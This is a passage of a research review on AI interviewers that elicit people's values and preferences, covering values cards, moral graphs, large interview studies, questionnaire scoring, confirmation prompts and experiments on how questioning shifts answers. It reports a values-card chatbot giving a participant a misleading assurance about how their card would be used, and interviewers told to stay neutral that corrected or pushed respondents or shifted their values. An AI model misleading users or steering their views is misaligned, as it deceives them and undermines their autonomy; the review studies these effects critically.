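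When asked whether the card was accurate, the participant said it was, as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the participant still said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the card. The published card omits this restriction. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because Klingefjord and colleagues collect cards to shape a model that everybody uses, and they report that this one went into the pool.

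They ran the process with 500 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% reached a card. The chatbot can therefore nearly always finish its procedure, but the 97% doesn't measure whether the cards are right, and it would include the participant who objected.

### Linking cards into a moral graph

The cards alone don't determine which value a chatbot should follow when two conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask participants which values are wiser than others in a given context. They define one value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one all along, or balance the old one against something the person had overlooked.

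People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes stories. It takes two related cards, works out what both are about, and describes a fictional person who moves from one to the other. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that they were after a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get there. Each participant reads three such stories, with the cards alongside, and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one, and the values and arrows together form the moral graph.

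Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in each context with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives a value more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value than for an arrow from a low-ranked one. Suppose many people think curiosity is wiser than discipline, and a few think a third value is wiser than curiosity. The third value then benefits from the votes for curiosity as well as its own.

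The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues call it coherent because it contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. But the graph had little more than one arrow per value, so a cycle had few chances to form. They also report that a card called "Informed Autonomy", the most common one among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in but fell slightly when cards were ranked by a plain count of votes. They take this as a sign that values held by people with relevant experience rise in the PageRank ranking. The example is promising, but it is only one card in one scenario.

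The stories are a bigger worry because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so readers may have been voting for a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving half the participants a story about the same two cards that presents the reverse change as the gain in wisdom.

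Participants liked the process. About 89% felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues cite the second result as showing that people endorse the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. (Whether endorsement would make a value authoritative is a separate matter.)

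### Does the format decide what counts as a value?

People's cards may fit together so well partly because the format leaves out whatever doesn't fit. For the participant who quoted "Thou shalt not kill", the commandment may have been the value itself. But a card is a list of things to notice, so it has no place for a prohibition, and the chatbot is instructed to look for what lies behind a rule. The same would happen to a pacifist's absolute refusal to kill. If an opponent and a supporter of legal abortion both end up with cards about conscience and care, they may have found common ground, or the format may have left out their disagreement.

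Klingefjord and colleagues reply that a record meant to guide a chatbot must be specific enough to judge an answer by, and slogans aren't. They also argue that a political position is a poor guide to the values behind it. Someone might favour companies without hierarchies because they want to hear from people with little power, because they think hierarchies are inefficient, or because all their friends agree. Asking about the person's own choices distinguishes these reasons. They also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was. People with highly ideological answers felt just as well represented at the end as everyone else.

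The point about usefulness is convincing, since "help her find people with more life experience" gives a chatbot much more guidance on how to talk to a frightened girl than "pro-life" does. The evidence that nothing important goes missing is much weaker. The survey asked whether the values people had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. A person could honestly say yes while believing that the card had left out the most important thing. Asking people what was missing would have been a better test.

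The cards may also be less specific than Klingefjord and colleagues hoped. The researchers showed participants cards from conversations about the scenario they had chosen and about the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but the cards could equally be too vague for anyone to tell whether they came from a conversation about abortion or one about homework.

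### Sorting 80,508 interviews into categories

When there are too many interviews to read, researchers usually rely on codes to summarize them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is the largest example so far. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts an interview guide that researchers revise, conducts the interviews and looks for themes in the answers. Anthropic had earlier tried this interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals.

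For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. Nearly half were in North America or Western Europe. All of them had already found a reason to use Claude and were willing to be interviewed by it, so Anthropic's finding that 67% of people view AI positively describes keen users of one product, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The interview also asked about hopes before concerns.

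To find out what people wanted, the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then put each person into one main category. The largest was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, followed by "personal transformation" (13.7%), "life management" (13.5%) and "time freedom" (11.1%). Claude could code several concerns per person, and people raised 2.3 on average.

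These rules greatly affect the results, even if Claude applies them perfectly. Learning was the main wish of only 8.4% of people, but 33% talked about AI's benefits for learning at some point in the interview. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7% if Claude counted only answers to the question about concerns, and for 37% if it counted the whole interview. Someone who reads that 8.4% of people want AI to help them learn could easily conclude that the other 91.6% don't.

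Assigning each person a single category also forces a choice between what they say first and what they say later. Many began by talking about productivity, then talked about their families when the interviewer asked what achieving this would make possible. A worker in Colombia, for example, said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday. Anthropic concludes that the wish to automate email "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family".

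That may be right, but the follow-up question would produce this pattern in almost anyone. If you keep asking people what something is for, their answers will move from practical things to family, health and free time. The values-card chatbot does much the same when it asks what good a rule protects. The Colombian worker may want time with their mother and also want to be good at their job. Recording both answers, along with the question that prompted each, would let readers decide how much weight to give the change.

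### Scores from casual chat

Scale scores record how strongly someone holds a value, which codes don't. In principle, a language model can fill in a questionnaire on someone's behalf from their conversations, even ones that weren't about values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot called Day for about a month. They recruited the participants, all in their twenties, through personal and professional contacts. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about work, gaming, cheap recipes and whatever else was on their minds.

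Participants also completed a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 57 items cover 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. A language model then used each person's chat logs to answer the same items for them. Across the values, its scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, it gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time.

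Two people who ticked boxes at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. A prediction is even more likely to be within a point when everyone gives similar answers. For the value of developing one's own ideas, the model was within a point 74.6% of the time, but its agreement with people's answers was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance. Presumably most people rated this value highly, so the model could be within a point for most of them by predicting a high rating for everyone.

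The model made its more interesting mistakes when it had little evidence. One man rated the importance of being wealthy at 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another man rated the importance of his country's security and stability at 5. He had never brought the subject up with Day, so the model inferred that he didn't care and gave a 2. When he read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but Yun and colleagues suspect that a fluent explanation persuaded him to give up a value he held.

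The study also included a check that avoided this problem. Before seeing any explanations, participants compared two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their questionnaire as the better picture. Some who chose the model's chart had reason to distrust their questionnaire answers. One had misread some of the questions, and another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to pick the middle of a scale.

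Surprisingly, 19 questionnaire scores were almost as useful as a month of conversation for imitating a participant. Yun and colleagues had a language model answer questions as if it were the participant, and asked the participant to rate how much each answer was like them. On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on the chat logs averaged 4.83 out of 6, and answers based only on the questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. However, the ratings don't separate whether an answer matched the person's opinion from whether it sounded like them.

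### Scores from an interview

Since the model did badly on subjects that never came up, an obvious improvement is to cover them all. *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) turned a ten-item questionnaire into an interview that covers every item. The questionnaire measures self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can deal with problems. Self-efficacy isn't a value, but a questionnaire about values could be converted the same way.

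For each item, a planner (a language model with its own instructions) decides whether the person has said enough or needs a follow-up question, and an interviewer writes the next message. Afterwards, a scorer picks out the statements relevant to the item, gives a score and explains it. If those statements are too vague, the scorer searches the rest of the interview.

Eighteen people did both the interview and the questionnaire, half in each order. The two sets of scores didn't differ significantly on average, but with 18 people only a large difference would have shown up. The correlation between them was 0.58, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.82.

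The interview scores were also less consistent. All ten items are meant to measure the same thing, so a person who scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the interview. In a further analysis, nine of the ten questionnaire items clearly reflected a shared factor, compared with four of the ten interview scores. This inconsistency also limits how strongly the two measures can correlate. Even if both measured exactly the same thing, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.849 × 0.598), or about 0.71, so the observed 0.58 should be compared with 0.71 rather than 1.

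Some of the questionnaire's consistency may come from people ticking similar boxes for similar statements on the same page. In the interview, each item tends to get its own story, and one story may go well and the next badly. Several participants complained about this, and one wrote that "just raising one example is not enough" to evaluate a person. If Ana's interviewer asks about noise and she describes her worst winter, the score will reflect that winter. Asking for a second example, preferably a typical week, would help.

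At the end, participants saw their own scores next to the AI's and decided which to keep where the two differed. They kept the AI's score in 38 of 72 cases and their own in 31, and chose a different score in three. Some said they had been too hard on themselves, or that the AI had found examples that contradicted their answer, which are good reasons to change a score. But the screen showed the AI's reasoning and highlighted its evidence, while the participant's own score came with no argument. Qin and colleagues therefore can't tell how many people corrected a mistake and how many were swayed by the one-sided presentation. Hiding the source of each score and leaving out the reasoning until people had chosen, as Yun and colleagues did with their charts, would have helped to separate the two.

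### Asking "Is that correct?"

Most systems check a record by reading it back to the person and asking whether it is right. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in an experiment with 1,800 people in July 2024. In one of the three groups, with about 600 people, a chatbot assigned each open answer to a category, told the respondent how it had interpreted the answer, and asked, "Is that correct?" Three human coders later categorised 100 of the answers to each question for themselves.

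| Question | Codes that respondents confirmed | Codes that human coders agreed with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important problem facing the country | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents said yes at nearly the same rate for every question, however well the chatbot had done by the coders' standards. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence. Another possible explanation is that respondents knew what they had meant, while the coders had only a few typed words. But the coders found that between 10% and 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, and respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time. It seems unlikely that so many of the people whose answers fitted no category had meant something on the list.

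If we assume for now that the coders were always right, 67 of every 100 codes for the reasons people gave for their view of the economy were correct. Respondents confirmed 96, so they must have confirmed at least 29 of the 33 wrong ones. Before asking, a researcher could be 67% sure of any given code. After a yes, the researcher could be at most 70% sure (67/96). Asking took little effort and had no measurable effect on how people rated the survey, but the researcher learned almost nothing from it.

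The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at catching the rest. They may even check a record less carefully when it is usually right.

A long conversation beforehand could make this worse. Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) ran an experiment with 180 people, in which those who had answered clarifying questions reviewed recommendations less and accepted more faulty ones. Applying this result to records is an inference, since the study concerned recommendations. But after twenty minutes of thoughtful questions about her sleep, Ana might assume that the assistant must have understood her and press "yes" without reading to the end.

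### Picking your own summary from several

Someone who agrees with everything will answer yes to "Is that correct?" even when the chatbot is wrong. Barari and colleagues suggest showing a list of categories instead, with the chatbot's choice as the default. A list makes the alternatives visible, but people tend to leave defaults alone, so starting with nothing selected would be safer.

The same idea works for longer records. After the interview, the assistant could show Ana four summaries in random order and ask which is hers. If she picks without reading, she has a 25% chance of being right. Suppose 60% of renters pick the right one. If everyone either recognises their own summary or guesses, then about 47% recognised it and a quarter of the other 53% guessed correctly. The same renters might have approved 95% of the summaries if they had been asked a yes-or-no question.

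The test works only if the other three summaries are similar to Ana's. If they belong to a student, a retired couple and someone with two dogs, she will find hers at once, and her choice won't show whether it describes her preferences accurately. At least one of the three should be Ana's own summary with a single change, such as rent placed above quiet, and the rest should come from renters with similar budgets and needs. All four should leave out anecdotes, because otherwise she will recognise hers from the mention of the bar downstairs without considering what it says she wants.

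Before showing someone a new values card, Klingefjord and colleagues' software looks for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it finds one, shows that instead. So some people approve cards that came from a stranger's conversation. When asked later, 95% said their final card represented them well. This could mean that the matching works, or that people will approve any card that sounds decent. An easy way to tell would be to show some participants a random card from the same scenario. If 90% approved those too, the 95% would be very weak evidence that the matching works.

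Ana may recognise a summary that doesn't predict her choices, just as liking a summary didn't guarantee that it was predictive in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment. So the assistant needs to test the record on a few held-out choices before using it, such as whether Ana accepts or rejects each of three real flats. It should also ask her what is missing, since she can't pick out something that none of the four summaries contains.

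If Ana picks the wrong summary, the assistant could show her the two side by side and ask which sentence made the difference. It shouldn't explain why the other one is right. Perhaps she chose the one that ranks rent above quiet because her pay rise was smaller than she had hoped, and nobody had asked her about that.

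## Testing whether the questioning changed the answer

Ana might recognise her summary among the four, and the summary might predict her choices well, yet it could still describe a preference she didn't have before the interview. Suppose she would have rated the importance of quiet at 4 out of 7 beforehand, and rates it at 6 afterwards. If the interview caused the change, that is a questioning effect. Whether 6 is a better answer than 4 is a separate question that arises only once someone has shown that the interview made a difference. An interviewer can have this effect even when it has been instructed to stay neutral and uses none of the arguments that a chatbot built to persuade would use.

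### What to compare with what

Ana's rating could have gone up for several reasons. People's answers vary from one asking to the next, as Zaller and Feldman's figures showed. Being asked twice also let her revise her answer. She had to put her reasons into words, which she could have done on a form, and the interviewer asked her specific follow-up questions. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) reports two survey experiments that support the idea that asking the same people twice produces larger effects because it lets them update their answers.

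Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 122 Americans discuss military spending with a chatbot instructed to give balanced replies and avoid persuading them. Participants' support for higher spending fell by an average of 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.135, so chance alone would rarely produce an average fall that large, although it didn't meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Nobody in the study answered twice without a conversation in between, so the chatbot may have changed people's views, or they may have answered slightly differently simply because they were asked again.

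Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose a designer randomly sends renters to different formats and asks all of them the same question once, at the end. Without any questioning, the groups would have had nearly the same average, so any difference must come from the format or from chance. The ratings for quiet might look like this:

| What renters did first | Average importance of quiet (1 to 7) |
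| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4.2 |
| Typed an answer to one fixed open question | 4.5 |
| Talked to an AI interviewer | 4.8 |

The interview raised the average by 0.6 points. Half of that increase also appears when people explain themselves in a text box, so it doesn't require an interviewer. The other half could come from the follow-up questions or from spending longer on the subject.

If the designer asks everyone again two weeks later and the groups then agree, the effect was temporary. This check is useful because effects don't always fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, discussed them with chatbots and rated them again, with a follow-up over two weeks. A control chatbot produced no detectable change, but the influence of a chatbot instructed to shift people's judgments grew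 during the follow-up.

The designer can also vary the order, so that some people answer the closed question before the interview and others after it. In the German study of migration, Wuttke and colleagues always put the interview first, so the conversation may have affected the survey scores, and no comparison in the study could show whether it did. Reversing the order for a random half of the participants would have allowed that comparison. It would also have tested the opposite possibility, which Wuttke and colleagues raise, that a survey's ready-made options suggest ideas to people.

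The groups also have to stay comparable, which they won't if impatient people abandon the interview but finish the form.

### The Ohio State and Houston experiment

Austin and colleagues, from Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the survey company CloudResearch, used most of these comparisons in a single experiment. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five groups. Everyone considered two policies: a way for undocumented immigrants to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and higher tariffs on imports. The closed question about each policy had seven possible answers.

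| Group | What people did for each policy |
| --- | --- |
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Closed, then "why" | Answered the closed question, then typed a reply to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Closed, then AI | Answered the closed question, then talked to the AI interviewer |
| AI, then closed | Talked to the AI interviewer, then answered the closed question |
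| AI only | Talked to the AI interviewer |

Afterwards, people answered questions about their personality and politics, and the survey ended with the same two closed questions. Of the 2,253 people who started, only 10 dropped out, all before reaching the part with the AI.

To test whether interviewing people first changes their answers, Austin and colleagues compared the "AI, then closed" group with the three groups that answered the closed question first. On immigration, people who had talked to the AI first were 0.35 points more supportive on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). The average would change by the same amount if about one person in three moved one step towards support. They found no such effect on tariffs.

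The interview may not account for all of the 0.35 points. Before the closed question, only this group read a sentence asking them to sum up their views now that they had "discussed this and thought it through". Reading it may make people try harder to give a considered, reasonable-sounding answer. Running the experiment without that sentence, or with a similar one for everybody, would show how much it contributed.

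The results differed between the two policies. A designer who had tested only the tariff question would have concluded that interviewing first is harmless. Ana's assistant would need its own test for the question about quiet, and probably a separate one for the question about rent.

### Giving reasons and changing answers

Austin and colleagues compared each person's first closed answer with the one at the end of the survey to test whether an interview changes an answer already given. Some people change their answer without any interview, so the closed-only group provides the baseline. The table gives the increase over that baseline, with 95% intervals in brackets.

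| | After a fixed "why" question | After an AI interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra people who changed their answer, immigration | 6 in 100 (2 to 11) | 13 in 100 (9 to 18) |
| Extra people who changed their answer, tariffs | 3 in 100 (−1 to 7) | 8 in 100 (4 to 11) |
| Added distance from the middle of the scale, immigration | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Added distance from the middle of the scale, tariffs | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

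The last two rows measure how extreme the answers are. The middle option counts as 0 and the two ends as 3, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds one point, as does moving from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". An average of 0.064 means a net movement of about six steps outwards per hundred people. This effect is small, and comparing the groups' average answers could easily miss it, because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

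The "why" question produced a weaker version of the same pattern. On immigration, it accounted for nearly half of the extra changes and almost all of the extra extremity, so part of the AI's apparent effect may come from giving reasons at all. The extremity figures are too imprecise to show whether the two formats differ, and the "why" question may not have increased extremity at all. The main evidence that the interview had an added effect is the number of people who changed their answers, which was about twice as high as with the "why" question on immigration and more than twice as high on tariffs.

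Other research suggests that giving reasons may have little effect by itself. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 people in Britain twice. Half of them wrote down their reasons before stating their position on six political issues, and the others gave only their positions. The reason-givers' answers were no more stable from one survey to the next, and they disagreed with one another about as much as the other group did. This is at odds with Zaller and Feldman's proposal that people build an answer from a sample of considerations, since writing out reasons should enlarge the sample and make the answers steadier. Blumenau notes that the results fit the view that people mostly use reasons to justify opinions they have reached by intuition.

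The two studies may not conflict, because they asked for reasons at different points. Blumenau's participants gave their reasons before committing to an answer. Those in Austin and colleagues' "why" group had already picked one, so they were in effect invited to defend it, and someone who has just defended "agree" may feel ready for "strongly agree". Blumenau also measured polarisation as disagreement between people, which isn't the same as distance from the middle of the scale. An experiment could test this explanation by randomly varying whether people give reasons before or after their first answer, and by using both measures.

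The interview got people to say more than the "why" question did. It added about 70 words to answers on immigration and 57 to answers on tariffs, more than doubling their length, and 0.75 and 0.63 reasons per person, respectively. The order of the interview and the closed question affected which reasons people gave. Those who favoured tariffs talked more about domestic production if they had answered the closed question first, and more about protecting jobs if the interview came first. Of 41 reasons, about nine differed clearly in frequency between the two orders, compared with about two expected by chance.

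The effects did not seem to come from any particular kind of person. Austin and colleagues made 588 comparisons across traits such as age, party and personality, and only 22 were statistically significant. That is 3.7%, less than the 5% expected if none of the traits mattered.

### Was the interviewer neutral?

An interviewer instructed to be neutral may not be, so Austin and colleagues had a language model check the transcripts. The interviewer broke an instruction in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. This is mostly an annoyance, although only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts. It is more worrying that the interviewer seemed to correct people in about 6% of interviews and to push back against their views in about 5%.

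When the researchers looked more closely, they found that many of the supposed pushbacks were requests for an example or elaborations of positions the respondent might hold. They conclude there was very little inappropriate behaviour. But elaborating on someone's possible position comes close to suggesting an answer, and the interviewer had been instructed not to put words in people's mouths. Repeating the analysis without those interviews would help show whether the immigration effect remains, though the comparison wouldn't be fully random, since what people say affects how the interviewer responds.

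*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025), a summary of the experiment for general readers, recommends that researchers treat AI as a possible source of attitude change as well as a measurement tool. Researchers can't detect such a change from people's satisfaction. The AI interviews lowered satisfaction by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, even though the longest version took about 14 minutes, compared with about six for the closed questions alone.

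### Counting reasons instead of trusting a summary

A designer may want to know whether an interview changes people's reasons as well as their positions. Austin and colleagues' results suggest that it is quick but unreliable to have a language model summarise each group's transcripts and then compare the summaries. They asked a model to list the main reasons people gave and estimate how common each was. Then they had it label each person's comments separately so they could count the reasons. The labels were good. The researchers checked 300 and found four that were clearly wrong and 16 that were doubtful. But the model's estimates often didn't match the counts. This is one summary, picked at random, of why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay.

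| Reason | How common according to the summary | Share who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
| Long-term residence | Medium | 14.1% |
| A simpler legal process | Low | 13.8% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |

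The summary put family concerns in the top category and the legal process in the bottom one, though people mentioned them almost equally often. It also listed security vetting as a separate reason, but the model never used it as a label, probably because it overlapped with having no criminal record. Different runs produced summaries with between one and 16 reasons.

If noise is a "high" concern in the summary for interviewed renters and a "medium" concern in the summary for those who filled in a form, the difference may come from the summarising. The designer should use one fixed list of reasons for both groups, have the model label each transcript without knowing which group it came from, and count how often each reason appears in each group.

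### A shift in values that nobody had mentioned

Austin and colleagues' interviewer asked people about the same policies that the closed questions covered. A conversation can also shift answers to questions it didn't cover. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give written advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, the poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that they and their partner both liked. All three dilemmas set someone's own interests against their ties to other people.

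After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of the Schwartz values questionnaire, which Yun and colleagues also used with the chatbot Day. Each item describes a person, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 items into three sets of 19 so that nobody rated the same description twice. In each set, seven items concern personal focus, such as independence, achievement and power, ten concern social focus, such as security, tradition and care for others, and two fall between these categories. The score is the average rating of the personal items minus the average rating of the social ones. If Ana averages 4.1 on the personal items and 4.5 on the social ones, she scores −0.4. Someone who rates every item one point higher than she does gets the same score, so the score reflects priorities rather than a general habit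 of giving high ratings.

The three sets aren't perfectly interchangeable. In a separate test with 100 people, average scores for some groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, about the size of the effect the experiment later found. Rahman and colleagues therefore rotated the order of the sets and the dilemmas, and adjusted for both in the analysis.

Nobody used AI for the first dilemma. Before writing their advice on the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three models had the same instructions, which named no values and described a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never tells them what to recommend. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text that AI had written about the same dilemma. For the third dilemma, everyone again worked without AI.

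The result for each model is the change in its group's score from the first dilemma to the second, minus the change in the control group.

| Model | Extra shift towards personal focus | As a share of the standard deviation (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Ana's score would rise by 0.43 if she rated three of the seven personal items one step higher. Most of the shift came from items about achievement and power. People's ratings of care for others hardly fell.

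The control group is well designed for one purpose. Its members saw the same screen with the same "thinking partner" label, and read 350 words or so of AI text about the dilemma. Seeing some AI text therefore can't explain the difference. Several other explanations remain:

- The conversations took longer. The groups that talked to a model spent a median of 3.7 minutes more on the second dilemma, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the exchange from the extra time and reflection.
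- The fixed text only restated points already in the dilemma. A live model could bring up new ones, such as what the job might do for the writer's career, and new points might have the same effect on a printed page.
- All three results rely on the same 50 people in the control group. If those people happened to change less than usual, all three models would look influential, so the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

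The control group's luck can't fully explain the results, however, because the scores of all three groups that talked to a model rose after the conversation and fell again after the next dilemma.

By the third dilemma, the three groups' differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of that shrinkage came from a rise in the control group's score. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 0.26, so a lasting shift of 0.2 points could have gone unnoticed. A few minutes had also passed since the conversation, and people were now thinking about a different dilemma. The shift might have lasted longer if they had kept thinking about the first subject, as Ana will when she goes straight from her interview to the listings.

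Participants rated the model's likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, among other things, but these ratings didn't reliably predict how far their values had moved. Asking users whether they found the interviewer fair therefore can't replace an experiment.

Rahman and colleagues also looked for the models' influence in the advice people wrote. They compared each text with the messages its writer had received and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the writer's own conversation, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Ana's assistant could use the same check to see whether her later answers borrow the interviewer's words, comparing them with her own interviewer's questions and with the questions another renter got about the same topic.

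People can ask a thinking partner for ideas, so it differs somewhat from an interviewer. But if Ana's interviewer discusses a dilemma with her and then immediately asks about her values, her answer may apply mainly to the next few minutes. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or independently of it, or asking again after a delay.

### Why GATE found no shift

Li and colleagues also checked whether questions from a language model had changed people's preferences, and reported that they had not. For each test item, such as an article or an email address, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering the model's questions with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph on their own. The two shares were close across the items.

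But writing a paragraph also makes people think about their preferences. If writing about articles and answering questions about them change what people want to read in the same way, both shares will move together and the points will stay on the line. Detecting that change would have required a third group that went straight to the test items.

The groups were also small. Each method had 30 or 31 people for the article and bread tasks, and between 19 and 26 for the email task. To work out what such groups can detect, a researcher usually asks how large a real difference must be to give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The answer is about 2.8 standard errors. For a yes-or-no item on which opinion is evenly divided, with *n* people in each group:

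smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

With 30 people per group, this gives 0.36, so the questioning would have had to move the share saying yes from 50% to 86% for a comparison on that item to have a good chance of detecting the change. With 20 people per group, the change would have had to be 44 percentage points. Li and colleagues' plot combined the three kinds of GATE questioning, so the article task compared about 92 people with 30. That lowers the required change only to 29 points, because the comparison group is still small.

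The immigration effect in Austin and colleagues' experiment was much smaller than this. The average shift was 0.35 points, or 0.18 of a standard deviation. If a yes-or-no question split the same opinions evenly, a shift of that size would change the answers of about 7 people in 100. A study would need roughly 800 people in each group to detect it reliably on one item.

The plot is more informative than any single item because it covers all of them. If GATE had made people much more inclined to say yes to everything, most of the points would have been on one side of the line. So a large, general shift is unlikely. The plot can't rule out moderate changes on particular items, such as more interest in health articles among people whom the model had asked about health.

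### How many people a test needs

For answers on a scale, the number of people depends on how much they differ from one another and on the smallest shift the designer cares about:

people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)²

The immigration answers in Austin and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of 1.94, so detecting a shift of 0.35 would take 2 × (2.8 × 1.94 / 0.35)², or about 480 people in each group. Austin and colleagues could detect it with about 417 people in the group that talked to the AI first because they compared that group with three other groups combined.

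Asking people the same question beforehand reduces the number, because the analysis can then account for how much each person already cared about quiet. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a person's earlier and later answers.

| Smallest shift to detect, in points | People per group, asked once | People per group, also asked beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1,480 | 530 |
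| 0.35 | 480 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 20 |

The saving is large, but the first question can affect the second. Ana may stick to her earlier answer to look consistent, or take the repeat as a hint to change it. Asking the first question a week or more earlier, among questions on other subjects, should reduce both problems.

A company with only 100 users to test can detect a shift of about 1.1 points if it asks them once, or about 0.65 if it also asks beforehand. If it detects no shift, it shouldn't claim that its interviewer has no effect. It can report the interval around its estimate, which might run from −0.7 to 0.8 and would show how uncertain the result is.

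### A test plan

This version is for the flat-hunting assistant, but only the questions need to change for other uses.

1. Pick one closed question whose answer the assistant will act on, such as "How important is a quiet flat to you, from 1 to 7?" Decide how small a shift would still change which flats it recommends, and use a pilot to estimate the standard deviation. If the figures are 0.35 and 1.94, each group needs about 480 people at the final measurement.
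2. Before anyone starts, randomly assign people to three groups. The first talks to the AI about films for ten minutes. The second types an answer to the interview's opening question, with no follow-ups, and then talks about films for the rest of the ten minutes. The third has the real interview, also for ten minutes. This keeps the total time and the contact with AI about equal.
3. Ask everyone the closed question straight afterwards, with identical wording and no introduction that mentions the conversation.
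4. Ask again two weeks later. If a quarter of the people are likely to drop out by then, start with 640 in each group.
5. To find out whether people change their minds in opposite directions, also ask the question a week before the test. Do this for a random half of each group, so that the other half shows whether the early question makes a difference.
6. Write down the main comparison before looking at any answers: the interview group against the film group, straight after the conversation. The second group then shows how much of the difference appears when people only explain themselves.
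7. Count people in the group they were assigned to, even if they left the interview halfway, and try to get a final answer from them anyway. Report how many left each group.
8. Read at least 50 interviews and mark every question that suggests an answer, praises one or attributes a view to the person. If there are many, fix the instructions and run the test again, because the result describes an interviewer that wasn't neutral.
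9. Report the average shift with its interval, the share of people who changed their answer and the change in distance from the middle of the scale. Give the figures for the same day and for two weeks later separately.
10. Repeat the test after changing the model, the instructions or the closed question.

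## When the model or its designer favours an answer

If the test shows that the interview raised Ana's rating for quiet from 4 to 6, someone still has to find out why. The model itself may favour one answer, it may echo whatever the user seems to think, or a designer may have chosen the wording to favour a particular result.

Suppose Ana says, "I'd quite like to live in the centre, but it's expensive." A bias in the model or a preference of its designer could affect which topic the interviewer raises next, which example it gives or how it paraphrases her.

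| Source of the pull | Topic | Example | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model leans towards saving money | "How much do you save each month?" | "Some people move further out and put the difference towards a deposit." | "So the centre is more than you can afford." |
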